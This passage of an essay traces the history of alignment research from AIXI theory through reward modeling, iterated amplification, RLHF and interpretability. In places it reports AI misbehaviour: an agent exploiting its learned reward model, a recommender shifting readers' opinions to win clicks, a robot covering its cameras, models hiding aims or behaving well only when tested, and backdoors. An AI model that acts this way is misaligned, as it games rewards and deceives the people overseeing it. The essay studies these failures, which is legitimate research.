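While Leike was a doctoral student, DeepMind published a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen, and its AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. He concluded that deep reinforcement learning was promising. His skills were in theory, but these systems had very little theory behind them, and what existed suggested that they shouldn't work. He could try to develop the missing mathematics, as many capable people had already tried to do, or he could run experiments. After a short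 postdoctoral position at Oxford he joined DeepMind, and in 2021 he became head of alignment at OpenAI, according to the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours.

Leike kept AIXI's framing of the problem. In AIXI, rewards come from outside the agent, and nothing in the equation makes them correspond to what anybody wants. He worked on that gap. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which he wrote with Legg, Tom Everitt and three others, proposes learning the reward from people's judgments. Experiments soon revealed failures that no theorem about AIXI would have predicted. In a game that gave points for shooting spiders, one agent learned to stand right beside a spider, start to fire and turn away, because the learned reward model counted the shot as a hit and the agent could repeat the move again and again.

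Leike gave the interview about three years after finishing his doctorate, so he may misremember some details. But he criticized himself in it, calling it a mistake to have become lost in technical details that matter for publishing papers on AIXI but carry over badly to real systems. His 2015 result with Hutter also confirms that he was still working heavily on the theory then.

### Everitt: what an agent has reason to do

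Everitt also did his doctorate with Hutter. In 2016 they and two colleagues compared idealized agents that can rewrite their own goals. An agent that judges each possible future by the goals it would have by then has every reason to give itself goals that are trivially easy to satisfy. An agent has no such reason if it judges the future by its present goals and foresees how a rewrite would change its behavior.

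At DeepMind, Everitt developed a way to find incentives like these in diagrams of cause and effect. Take a system that recommends articles and earns a reward for each click. Its choices affect readers' opinions, which affect what they click. A diagram with an arrow for each effect shows that the system may gain by changing those opinions. The method still involves theory about ideal agents, since it assumes that the system will find the best policy, but engineers can apply it to existing designs.

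### Kosoy: stating the assumptions

Vanessa Kosoy's agenda is the most direct continuation of Hutter's work. When Will Petillo interviewed her in 2023, she was an independent researcher supported by MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on risks to humanity's future. She has been unusually open about her premises. In 2018 she argued that solving alignment requires rigorous mathematics, because people may get only one attempt. She conjectured that natural concepts have useful mathematical theories, and that intelligence and values are natural concepts, unlike, say, Rococo architecture. She was less sure that anyone could build a powerful AI from simple mathematical principles.

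Part of her evidence was that humans evolved for a narrow range of tasks, such as gathering berries and running away from lions, but turned out to be good at many others, such as designing rockets. This would be surprising if intelligence were a collection of unrelated tricks. Ngo disputed this inference. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, attributed part of his difficulty in following her to their different starting assumptions.

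Kosoy's 2023 overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, starts from AIXI and sets out five things wrong with it or missing from it.

- AIXI needs unlimited computation, and the known methods that run in reasonable time cannot handle worlds as rich as ours.
- AIXI does well on average over all the worlds it considers, which doesn't guarantee that it does well in any particular one. Imagine two buttons, one leading to permanent bliss and the other to permanent misery, with no way to find out which is which. No agent can be sure of doing well there.
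- AIXI cares only about what it observes. A person can care how many people have malaria without ever meeting one of them.
- AIXI measures simplicity from its own point of view. Physicists' equations for particles are short, but equations for the colors reaching one person's retina would be horribly long.
- The theory defines an ideal agent, but gives no way to tell which real systems are agents or what they want.

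Kosoy does not consider AIXI's reliance on expected utility a problem. She accepts that the coherence theorems are not watertight but still treats them as evidence, and she gives more weight to the theories that economists, control engineers and computer scientists have built on expected utility. This is a reasonable way to choose a working assumption, though a theory can be useful for designing machines and still describe a future AI badly.

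### The agent inside its world

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both then at MIRI, had a more basic objection. AIXI can learn any environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could simulate AIXI, so the agent is larger than its world and made of different stuff. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares it to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen, acts only through the controller, can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. The paper contrasts him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same parts, and her choices are among the facts about it.

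Four problem areas follow from Emmy's situation.

**Decision theory** concerns what it means to choose. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and knows its own code. It searches for proofs about what each choice would pay, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5. P would then be true, because the agent did not take the $10, and logicians count any "if" statement with a false condition as true. The agent can prove that a proof of P would make P true, so by Löb's theorem, P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.

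Having the agent occasionally act at random, so that it learns what rewards its other options bring, helps in many cases but not all. For example, a security guard might get away with one theft that nobody could have predicted, but an employer who could see that the guard was inclined to steal would never have hired them.

**Embedded world-models** are models small enough to fit inside the world they describe. AIXI's guarantees about its actions assume that the true world is among its hypotheses, but Emmy, who is part of the world she models, cannot store even one complete hypothesis. Self-reference adds another difficulty, because the world can respond to her model in ways that make the model wrong.

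**Robust delegation** covers how an agent can trust its successor, a problem MIRI had already encountered through Löb's theorem. It also covers how a very intelligent successor can respect the goals of a maker who is slower, easy to manipulate and confused about what the world contains.

**Subsystem alignment** is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against it. An agent that wants to save the world might create a helper that only wants to make money, and the helper might propose profitable plans that wreck the world. Any search powerful enough to find good problem-solvers could create such a helper by accident.

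Demski and Garrabrant side with theorists who study idealizations nobody will build, so the reply that AIXI was never meant to run does not answer them. They claim that Emmy's problems differ in kind from Alexei's, so an approximation of Alexei that needs less compute would not solve them. But trained agents already act inside the world without anyone having solved these problems, which counts against the agenda because it shows that the problems are clearly no barrier to building such agents. The unsolved problems may still prevent people from knowing what a much more capable agent would do.

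### What separated them

Leike's short timelines fit his move to experiments, but it is unclear whether they caused it. Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that Leike gave a talk in 2019 arguing that general AI was about six years away, and that Legg was almost the only person at DeepMind who sympathized. Someone who expects so little time has a reason to work on existing systems, but Leike gave the talk after he had moved to experiments. He says the Atari program and AlphaGo taught him what kind of system general AI might be, though the same results could easily have made it seem closer. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that she was fairly optimistic her agenda would lead to a solution but found it much harder to say whether it would arrive in time. She responded by trying to recruit more researchers, and *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* links to a January 2026 call for people to work under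 her.

Where they worked explains some of the difference. DeepMind had agents to experiment on and engineers to train them, which an independent mathematician lacks. Yet Leike and Everitt shared a doctoral supervisor and an employer, and Everitt did much more theory. Leike had even worked with MIRI during his doctorate. His beliefs were also part of why he went to DeepMind. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said that people working on alignment should be part of the project that builds general AI, and he doubted that theory done separately could make everything go well.

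They do not divide neatly over whether AIXI could be repaired. Leike had repaired parts of it. He found a variant that does learn to act optimally in the long run, by repeatedly picking one hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting as though it were true. With Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI, he also gave AIXI-like agents a way to reason about one another, which ordinary AIXI cannot do because another AIXI is too complex to be among its hypotheses. Kosoy objects that this solution requires all the agents to share one of many possible devices for answering questions about each other, as if a single designer had made them compatible. She took this as a reason to look for a better repair, whereas Leike stopped because he no longer thought such results would tell him much about the systems people were going to build.

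Their sharpest disagreement is about evidence. Leike thought that experiments make sense if present systems can teach us something useful about future ones, and he judged that they could. Kosoy holds that without a theory nobody can be confident that a result will carry over to a larger system or a different design. Both positions are compatible with believing that intelligence has an exact mathematical description, so realism about rationality would not have predicted which of them went to a laboratory. It is also uncertain whether these views came before the work. Kosoy published hers in 2018, when her agenda already existed. Leike reached his after seeing what deep reinforcement learning could do, though Kosoy had seen the same results by then and kept to theory.

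## Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei: prosaic alignment without a new theory of intelligence

Like Leike, Paul Christiano moved from proving theorems about ideal reasoners to running experiments with human feedback. He co-wrote MIRI's 2013 result on theories that describe their own probabilities, and the paper on programs that cooperate by finding proofs about each other. From 2017 to 2021 he led alignment research at OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation. His writings suggest that he still believed in ideal rationality but didn't think people had to understand it before they could build a safe AI.

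### Christiano's early beliefs

In April 2012, Christiano tried to write down a goal that a very powerful AI could safely pursue, in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. The wiki page *Indirect normativity* defines this approach as specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Christiano imagined a person in a comfortable simulated world, with unlimited computing power and as much time to think as they want, who eventually writes down a utility function. The AI's goal is to maximize whatever function that person would write, and it can make reasonable guesses about the function without running the simulation. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution, but he thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

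Christiano took a similar attitude to decision theory. In *Indirect decision theory*, he asked whether people could let the AI answer the questions about ideal choice that MIRI wanted to answer first. He granted that expected utility might be a useful principle for organizing a system, but found the case for studying decision theory now "weaker and more subtle than is often assumed". People can hire an accountant without learning accountancy if they have some way to tell that the accountant is honest, and Christiano's later work was largely about how to tell whether an AI is honest.

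Christiano also had a view of the mind that made a new theory of intelligence seem less necessary. In *The monkey and the machine* (Christiano, 2017), he described his brain as quick reflexes that choose what he does and a slower deliberating part that only gives the reflexes more to react to. In this view, deciding to skip dessert means thinking "I'll regret this" and having a reflex that responds to the thought.

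That essay appeared three months after he set out the case for prosaic alignment, so it isn't evidence that he held this view of the mind first. But he had already expressed a similar view in the 2016 essay on prosaic alignment, where he thought it plausible that a large neural network could reproduce "fast" human cognition, and that adding simple mechanisms such as memory and attention could then make the system as capable as a person. If deliberation is mostly reflexes responding to their own output, people can build a mind without a separate theory of deliberation. This is the closest link in his writings between a belief about minds and the agenda he chose, although both appear in the same essay.

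### The argument of 2016

Christiano called an AI prosaic if it could match human behavior without revealing anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance that people would build one at more than 10 percent. To show the danger, he imagined a company run entirely by an AI trained with reinforcement learning to maximize profit. The company might sell cheaper widgets, but it might also extort people and influence governments. Its shareholders would benefit only while they controlled the AI's hardware and reward. People could agree to use only weaker systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

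Christiano argued that researchers already knew roughly what a prosaic AI would look like, because by definition it would contain no surprising new idea. He was answering researchers who thought that nobody could do useful work on alignment without knowing what powerful AI would look like. He also argued that waiting to find out had limited value. Suppose there are three possible designs, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and each needs a completely different method of alignment. A researcher who works on the most likely design has a 50 percent chance of doing something relevant, so an hour of work now is worth, on average, half an hour of work after the design is known. Waiting can therefore at most double the value of each hour. In general, it can multiply that value by at most 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely design. Christiano acknowledged in the comments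 that this is an average, and that an unlucky researcher might achieve far less.

Waiting also has a downside. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work matters about ten times as much if powerful AI arrives within 15 years as it does if AI arrives later, because fewer people will have worked on the problem if it arrives early.

Other opponents, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning a prosaic AI was probably infeasible and that people first needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to be confident that a problem has no solution, because that requires ruling out every possible approach. He added that if MIRI was right, strong evidence of that would be extremely valuable, since it might persuade AI researchers to coordinate or to build a different kind of AI. His reply does little to answer Yudkowsky, who mainly held that people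 would almost certainly fail to find and use a solution in time, rather than that none could exist.

None of this requires anyone to doubt that intelligence has a simple theory. A firm realist about rationality who gave prosaic AI a 10 percent chance would have the same reason to work on it. Christiano differed from MIRI in 2016 mainly in how likely he thought this kind of AI was and how solvable he thought the problem would be. His training may also have contributed. In a podcast interview with him, Filan (2021) noted that in 2017 he completed a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematics of what programs can learn from examples. That background suits a person to work on systems that learn, but also to prove theorems.

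### Iterated amplification

Christiano's best-known proposal is a way to use human feedback on questions too hard for people to judge. Suppose a town is deciding whether to replace its ferry with a bridge, and Maria, whose judgment everyone trusts, can spend only an hour on any question.

1. Maria answers many questions alone, and a model learns to imitate her. Its answer about the bridge is a rough guess.
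2. Maria takes up the bridge question with three copies of the model to help her. She asks one how much more a bridge would cost each year, another how many hours of travel it would save, and the last what an hour is worth to a traveler. They answer $1 million, 100,000 hours and $15. The time saved is worth $1.5 million, so she recommends the bridge. This step is amplification.
3. A new model learns to give, on its own, the answers that Maria and her helpers reach together. This step is distillation.
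4. Maria now gets three copies of the new model. The copy that estimates the cost can do as well as Maria would if she had helpers to ask about steel, wages and repairs. The cycle then repeats.

If each distillation were perfect, the models would imitate 1, 4, 13 and then 40 hours of Maria's thinking. After ten rounds the total would be 29,524 hours, or about fifteen years of full-time work, although Maria never spent more than an hour on a question. The hope was that if imitating a careful person is safe, a system built from such imitations could be far more capable than the person and still be safe.

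With endless rounds, the system would give the answer Maria would give if she could consult unlimited copies of herself, each of whom could do the same. Nobody could run that system, just as nobody could run AIXI. It revises the idealized thinker from 2012 by replacing one long reflection with a huge number of short ones. The conditions are less ideal, because Maria is in the real world and might receive misleading messages from a hostile AI, but the standard is still what a person would conclude after far more thought than anyone can do.

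This makes it hard to sort researchers into those who believe in ideal rationality and those who don't. Unlike Hutter, who idealized an agent's choices, Christiano idealized human judgment. Idealized reflection remains part of the plan at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded in 2021. In a personal account of ARC's agenda, one of its researchers favored an AI that follows its user's current preferences about safety and learning, and defers to the user's future self on hard questions. The researcher said the most neglected part of ARC's work was choosing what to align an AI to.

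Yudkowsky objected in 2018 that amplification assumes the hard part is already solved. Training checks a model's answers, so a model might learn to answer as Maria would while internally optimizing for something else. Small errors of imitation could also grow from one round to the next. Even perfect copies of Maria might not form a trustworthy system. Thousands of them following written instructions could carry out a procedure that none of them understood, and then her good intentions would guarantee very little. If they did only what each of them could understand in an hour, they might never discover anything that takes years to learn.

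Christiano thought the imitation need not be perfect. An assistant that roughly wants to help will also want people to find and correct its faults, so errors might shrink over time. He also hoped that Maria and her helpers, who together are more capable than the model they are training, could inspect it for hidden aims. Both replies depend on the process starting close enough to a helpful assistant, which is part of what Yudkowsky doubted.

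Experiments have not settled which of them is right. In 2018 Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei showed that a model could learn to solve five kinds of algorithmic puzzle in this way without seeing the correct answers to whole problems. But in place of Maria they used a simple program already written to divide up each puzzle, and no such program exists for questions about bridges, let alone values.

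### Amodei and the belief in scale

Dario Amodei came to safety from machine learning. In 2016 he was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, written with Christiano, Chris Olah, John Schulman and two others. The paper describes five ways a learning system could cause accidents, using a cleaning robot as an example. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going around it, or cover its cameras so that it sees no mess. It might need to know what on the floor is rubbish when its owner has no time to answer every question. It might try a wet mop on an electrical outlet while learning, or use habits from an office on a factory floor where they are dangerous. A reader could accept all of this without any view about the nature of intelligence, and engineers could begin work on the problems with existing systems.

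Amodei's more distinctive belief was, roughly, that large networks with enough data and computing power would become generally intelligent without much further insight. In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls that Amodei wrote a long document around 2018 defending this "big blob of compute" hypothesis. Amodei never released it, so the evidence for its date is mostly memory. He has traced the idea to his work on speech recognition at Baidu in 2014, where larger networks trained on more data kept getting better, so it was partly a generalization from experiments. But nobody had run an experiment that could show whether the trend would continue up to human ability, and most researchers did not expect it to.

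Amodei pushed OpenAI to build GPT-2 and then GPT-3, each far larger than the language model before it. According to Ngo, Amodei argued partly that alignment research needed more capable models, and partly, it seems, that OpenAI should increase its lead over China. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Geoffrey Irving, who also worked on alignment at OpenAI, agreed, and later recalled that his group had struggled to get models to follow instructions before deciding to "just make the language models stronger". Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2.

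All three thought that known methods might produce very capable AI, and all three worked on learning from human feedback. That expectation explains why they studied neural networks instead of ideal agents, but not why Amodei and Irving wanted larger models sooner and Christiano did not. Explaining that difference requires their views about strategy, such as whether safety research would gain more from a stronger model than it would lose from faster progress.

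Their early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was modest in scale. In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Legg, Amodei and two colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short clips looked more like a backflip. Christiano saw RLHF as a step toward amplification, because researchers needed a way to train on people's judgments before they could train on judgments people made with AI help. OpenAI then applied RLHF to language models, which led to InstructGPT and contributed to ChatGPT.

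### Irving and Hassabis on language

At DeepMind, a philosophical disagreement hindered similar work. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, believed that language without grounding in the real world was of limited value. A person knows what "heavy" means from lifting things, whereas a language model is trained only on the word's use in text. Ngo recalls that, around 2018, most of the few people at DeepMind who were thinking seriously about general AI considered a real or simulated body crucial. The company paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 or even GPT-2.

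Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and argued the opposite in the paper "Language Is Enough". He reasoned that the people who wrote the text had lifted things, so their writing already reflected that experience. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led development of Sparrow, which added RLHF. Hassabis later said he had expected this to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy".

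This is one of the better cases for the idea that beliefs about minds shape research. DeepMind had money, computing power and excellent engineers, so a lack of resources cannot explain its slow start on language. But its senior scientists also expected progress to come from new algorithms and saw the GPT models as engineering, which may have contributed. It is also unclear how much Irving's philosophical argument changed anyone's mind. Sebastian Mallaby, in a book about DeepMind that Ngo quotes, writes that Irving knew OpenAI had already built unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. Irving could not say so, but he could tell his new colleagues with some authority that they were falling behind.

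### From feedback to assistants at Anthropic

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company's first paper, "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment," described building such an assistant and training it to be helpful, honest and harmless. It argued that anyone who can address a problem directly needs a good excuse for not doing so. Alignment researchers used to have one, because there was no highly capable general AI to study, but the paper said this excuse no longer applied. Christiano had said in 2016 that they did not need to wait for such systems, and Anthropic now had one to work on.

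Anthropic's researchers next replaced many of the human judgments in RLHF with judgments made by a model that follows written principles. Like amplification, this uses AI to help supervise AI. But Ngo points out that Christiano, Irving and Leike had justified RLHF as a first step toward methods by which people could reliably check work beyond their own ability. In his view that next step "never came", and companies gave more and more of the checking to models instead. He knew of only two attempts at more principled research of this kind at OpenAI, and neither got very far. (Anthropic also supported Olah's interpretability research, which Ngo exempts from much of this criticism.)

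### The dispute over what followed from the prediction

Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, accepts that Christiano's prediction came true. AI has come much closer to general intelligence without anyone discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. But he denies that the research strategy followed from that prediction. He argues that Christiano treated building an AI and aligning it as separate steps, and assumed that a deeper understanding of intelligence would mainly help people who wanted to build a different kind of AI. This overlooks the possibility that people build AI by scaling known methods and then need a new theory to align it. Ngo now favors agent foundations for this reason.

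The logical point seems right. Even if we can build AI without a theory of intelligence, we may still need one to align it. Christiano (2026) has since accepted a related criticism in *Returning to ARC*. He considers his 2016 essay a good description of AI in 2026, but says that it focused too much on new methods and that he underrated scientific understanding. He now thinks that understanding should be the large majority of alignment work. He mainly means understanding how neural networks learn and generalize, not the theory of agents that Ngo has in mind.

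Ngo also faults Christiano for joining OpenAI and not criticizing it in public, which he says allowed the success of Christiano's predictions to count in favor of the company's whole strategy. Ngo adds that he did no better when he worked there himself. *AI alignment topics*, Christiano's undated set of funding criteria, asks for research that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. Ngo thinks RLHF failed this test because it helped make chatbots useful and so brought many billions of dollars into AI.

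Researchers dispute how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue. Ngo cited OpenAI's finding that its human raters preferred an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Another researcher, Beth Barnes, objected that the smaller model had been trained to please those particular raters. Ngo conceded that accounting for this could greatly reduce the apparent advantage.

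Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defended Christiano in the comments on *What just happened?*. He thought most of Christiano's reasons for working on RLHF looked solid in retrospect. Anyone testing a more elaborate method, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, would need to compare it with RLHF to tell whether the debate improved on human ratings alone. Marks also considered language models safer than the likely alternatives, since they reason in text that people can read and are useful for tasks that no program can score. On this view, Christiano and Amodei were right about the technology and right to work with it early. But Marks thought one of Christiano's arguments, that faster progress early on would prevent more sudden progress later, looked bad or half-baked in hindsight.

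Ngo replied that most of what had gone well was luck. But a commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, a critic of prosaic alignment, had praised a paper in which OpenAI researchers used human feedback to train a model to summarize text. Yudkowsky liked that they had realized the method would break down if they pushed it too hard, and had measured when it did. Ngo said this made him somewhat more inclined to see RLHF as a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

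Amodei's forecast was right about the direction but too early, since according to Ngo he expected general AI to have arrived by now. Its success is also weak evidence about whether the alignment methods work. Christiano writes that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent. He gives a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and thinks that even if they hold up, people might apply them too carelessly. In September 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, and in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* he puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 15 percent over three years. That estimate is far below MIRI's near-certainty of failure, but it does not suggest that events have vindicated prosaic alignment.

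### Christiano's return to theory

Christiano had already left experimental work by then. In *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer session, he said he had left OpenAI largely to work on conceptual and theoretical problems, which he had generally expected to return to. He might have been making his career sound more planned than it was, but he gave up a senior post at a leading company to start a small theory group, which is hard to explain by money or status. Ngo answered that the rewards of working at such a company diminish after a few years.

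ARC once described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, which uses proofs to show that a program behaves as intended. It has also studied hidden "backdoors" in trained models. After evaluating advanced models for the US government, Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director. ARC now plans to explain why a network behaves as it does during training, use the explanation to predict its behavior in new situations, and train it against that prediction.

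An example from number theory shows what ARC means by an explanation. Suppose you want to estimate what fraction of the numbers below 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. You could test 1,000 at random, find that 520 do, and guess 52 percent. ARC's method instead starts with a reason to expect half, and treats each number as giving no information about the others. The sample contains 20 more such numbers than expected, so the method adds only 20 to its estimate of half a billion, which stays at almost exactly 50 percent. The method never assumes that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. This matters because an AI might behave well in every test and badly once it judges that nobody is testing it.

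Christiano says the plan rests on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, so that nothing works by coincidence. He calls this philosophically bold but thinks it is very likely true. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior, and he thinks this is less likely than not. He isn't claiming that intelligence has a simple theory, since the explanation of a model with trillions of parameters might itself be enormous. But the first bet is a belief about computation that no experiment has settled, and ARC's agenda depends on it more directly than the 2016 argument depended on any view of the mind.

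ARC's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of a simple kind of neural network from its weights alone, by calculating how the statistics of the inputs change from layer to layer. This takes less computation than running the network on many random inputs, and ARC has opened a public contest to improve on it. But these networks are random and lack the structure that training produces. The ARC researcher admits that the group does not yet fully understand even one nontrivial problem about how to find and use such structure. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that they will know within six to twelve months.

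## Chris Olah: neural networks as objects for natural science

Chris Olah, one of Christiano's co-authors on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was trying to understand the insides of neural networks years before Christiano decided that understanding should be most of alignment work. Olah believed that a trained network contains structure a person can make sense of, and that it can be found by looking closely, as a biologist looks at cells. He was confident that the structure exists before he had his agenda, but he seems to have adopted the biologist's method only after more mathematical approaches failed.

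### From topology to the microscope

Olah left university to support an acquaintance facing false terrorism charges. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to work on whatever he liked, and he spent about a year on 3D printers. In a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he recalled that he was then drawn to machine learning because neural networks could do things that nobody knew how to program, and nobody knew what was going on inside them. He said this question "just really hooked me".

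Chance played a part too. Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks, ran a seminar series in Toronto and treated Olah much like a graduate student for six months or a year. Olah's main collaborator on 3D printing had dropped out, and Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell had told him over dinner that the project didn't seem valuable. This helps to explain why Olah entered machine learning, but not why he tried to understand the internals of networks. Most people in the field were not trying to do so, and a colleague he respected once told him that all interpretability research was "bullshit".

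His April 2014 essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* supports his memory of what he believed. In it he wrote that it is hard to tell what a neural network is really doing, but that pictures can make the behavior of very small networks completely understandable. He thanked Nielsen and Dario Amodei for comments and did not mention AI safety.

Its method was closer to Hutter's than to a biologist's. Suppose red dots fill a small disc and blue dots form a ring around it. A network has to sort them by color, and its last step can only draw a straight line between the two groups. If each layer has two neurons and is of the smooth kind Olah considered, the network can stretch and squash the plane but can't cut or fold it. The ring therefore still surrounds the disc after any number of layers, and no straight line separates them. If a layer flattens the plane onto a line, some red dots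 land among the blue ones. A third neuron solves the problem by letting the network lift the disc out of the ring.

Olah said in 2021 that this approach works only for the most trivial networks. Commenting on *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), he wrote that he had tried really hard to use topology but had made little progress with it after a decade. By January 2015, in *Visualizing Representations*, he was comparing pictures of a network's internals to the view through a telescope. He finally settled on working out what each neuron does and how the neurons connect, which he calls an "almost stupidly simple approach".

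He had also come to distrust theorizing about safety. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, also from 2021, he said that reasoning about the problem a priori can easily lead people astray, and that he had often been wrong. MIRI drew nearly the opposite lesson from how little anyone knew about future AI. But Olah said this after seven years of interpretability work, so his distrust may have come from that work.

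### Three claims and a car

In March 2020, when Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI, he and his colleagues published *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which set out three claims about neural networks. They followed the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third was badly wrong. Olah and his colleagues thought it useful to state a strong claim even if it might turn out false.

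1. Features are the basic units of a network. A feature responds to something people can describe, such as a curve or a floppy ear. It corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons, though often a single neuron is enough.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can read these circuits as algorithms. A weight is a number that determines how strongly one neuron excites another, or inhibits it if the number is negative.
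3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks. The team called this universality.

Their examples came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One neuron in its middle layers detects cars, using features from the previous layer. It responds to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom.

For example, with invented numbers, the neuron could add 2 for windows at the top and 2 for wheels at the bottom, subtract 2 for either one in the wrong place, and then subtract 3. If the total is negative, the neuron outputs zero.

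| Picture | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 1 |
| Car upside down | −2 − 2 − 3 = −7 | 0 |
| Upstairs windows of a house | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 |

Someone who knew which earlier neurons detect windows and wheels could predict all three results from the weights, without showing the network a picture. They could also predict the effect of changing a weight, then test the prediction.

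The team's best evidence was for neurons that detect curves. These neurons responded strongly to drawings of curves but not to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers gradually rotated a picture, one neuron stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle started. They could also set the weights by hand, following their account of the circuit, and get a detector that behaved much like the original. The evidence for universality was weaker. The team had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in several networks, but called this evidence anecdotal.

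### Looking before theorizing

If features are real and readable, it makes sense to spend thousands of hours studying one network before proposing a general theory of networks. The team did this and found things it had not expected. For example, some neurons respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and blur on the other, which helps find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. Someone listing likely features in advance would probably have left these out.

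Olah's view of evidence also came from natural science. Many machine learning researchers wanted a benchmark to score interpretability methods, and human-computer interaction researchers wanted to ask whether an explanation had helped people. Olah told 80,000 Hours that the question was whether a statement about a network is true, not whether it is useful. He compared circuits to the axioms of mathematics, a foundation to which people could trace larger claims.

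The obvious difficulty was size. In 2021 the largest circuit that anyone on his side of the field had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Olah had some reasons for optimism. Many curve detectors are rotated copies of each other, so understanding one made that circuit about fifty times simpler. He also thought better networks have clearer concepts. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2019) described Olah's guess that networks would become easier to understand until they reached about human ability, and then their concepts would become increasingly alien. Olah replied that the post described his views pretty accurately.

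Daniel Filan doubted this in a later review posted under Hubinger's account. He argued that a network could use humanlike concepts that people couldn't find by inspecting neurons, just as neuroscientists struggle to find a person's concepts in the wiring of the brain. His example was Go, where players had learned a lot from watching strong programs play, but as far as he knew nobody had learned anything about the game by looking inside one.

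### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

*Zoom In* had already described an obstacle, which is that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each have five unrelated meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads its car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The team called this superposition, and it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons.

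Suppose two neurons have to represent three features: cars, dogs and boats. The network can give each feature a direction in the plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

- car = (1, 0)
- dog = (−0.5, 0.87)
- boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

To measure how strongly a feature is present, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching component of that feature's direction, adds the results, and sets negative totals to zero. A picture of a car produces the activity (1, 0). The totals are 1 for car and −0.5 for dog and boat, so the layer correctly detects only a car. A picture with a car and a dog produces (0.5, 0.87), which gives 0.5 for each of them and zero for boat. Both signals are half as strong as they should be, so the scheme works well only if the features seldom appear together.

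Superposition is consistent with the first claim, which allowed features to be combinations of neurons. But it means that looking at neurons one by one will often fail, so researchers need a way to find the right combinations. From 2023 their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activity of the network they are studying.

1. Researchers record the activity *x* of one layer on a very large amount of text.
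2. The autoencoder turns *x* into a much longer list of numbers *f*, one for each candidate feature.
3. It then uses *f* to produce *x̂*, a reconstruction of the original activity.
4. Training reduces |*x* − *x̂*|² + λΣ*f*ᵢ. The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets how much that matters.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a team at Anthropic that included Olah used this method to separate a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. The next year, Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in public use. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text in several languages. When researchers amplified it, Claude brought the bridge into unrelated answers and described itself as the bridge. This is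 good evidence for Olah's first claim, since changing a direction changed the model's behavior as the researchers' interpretation predicted.

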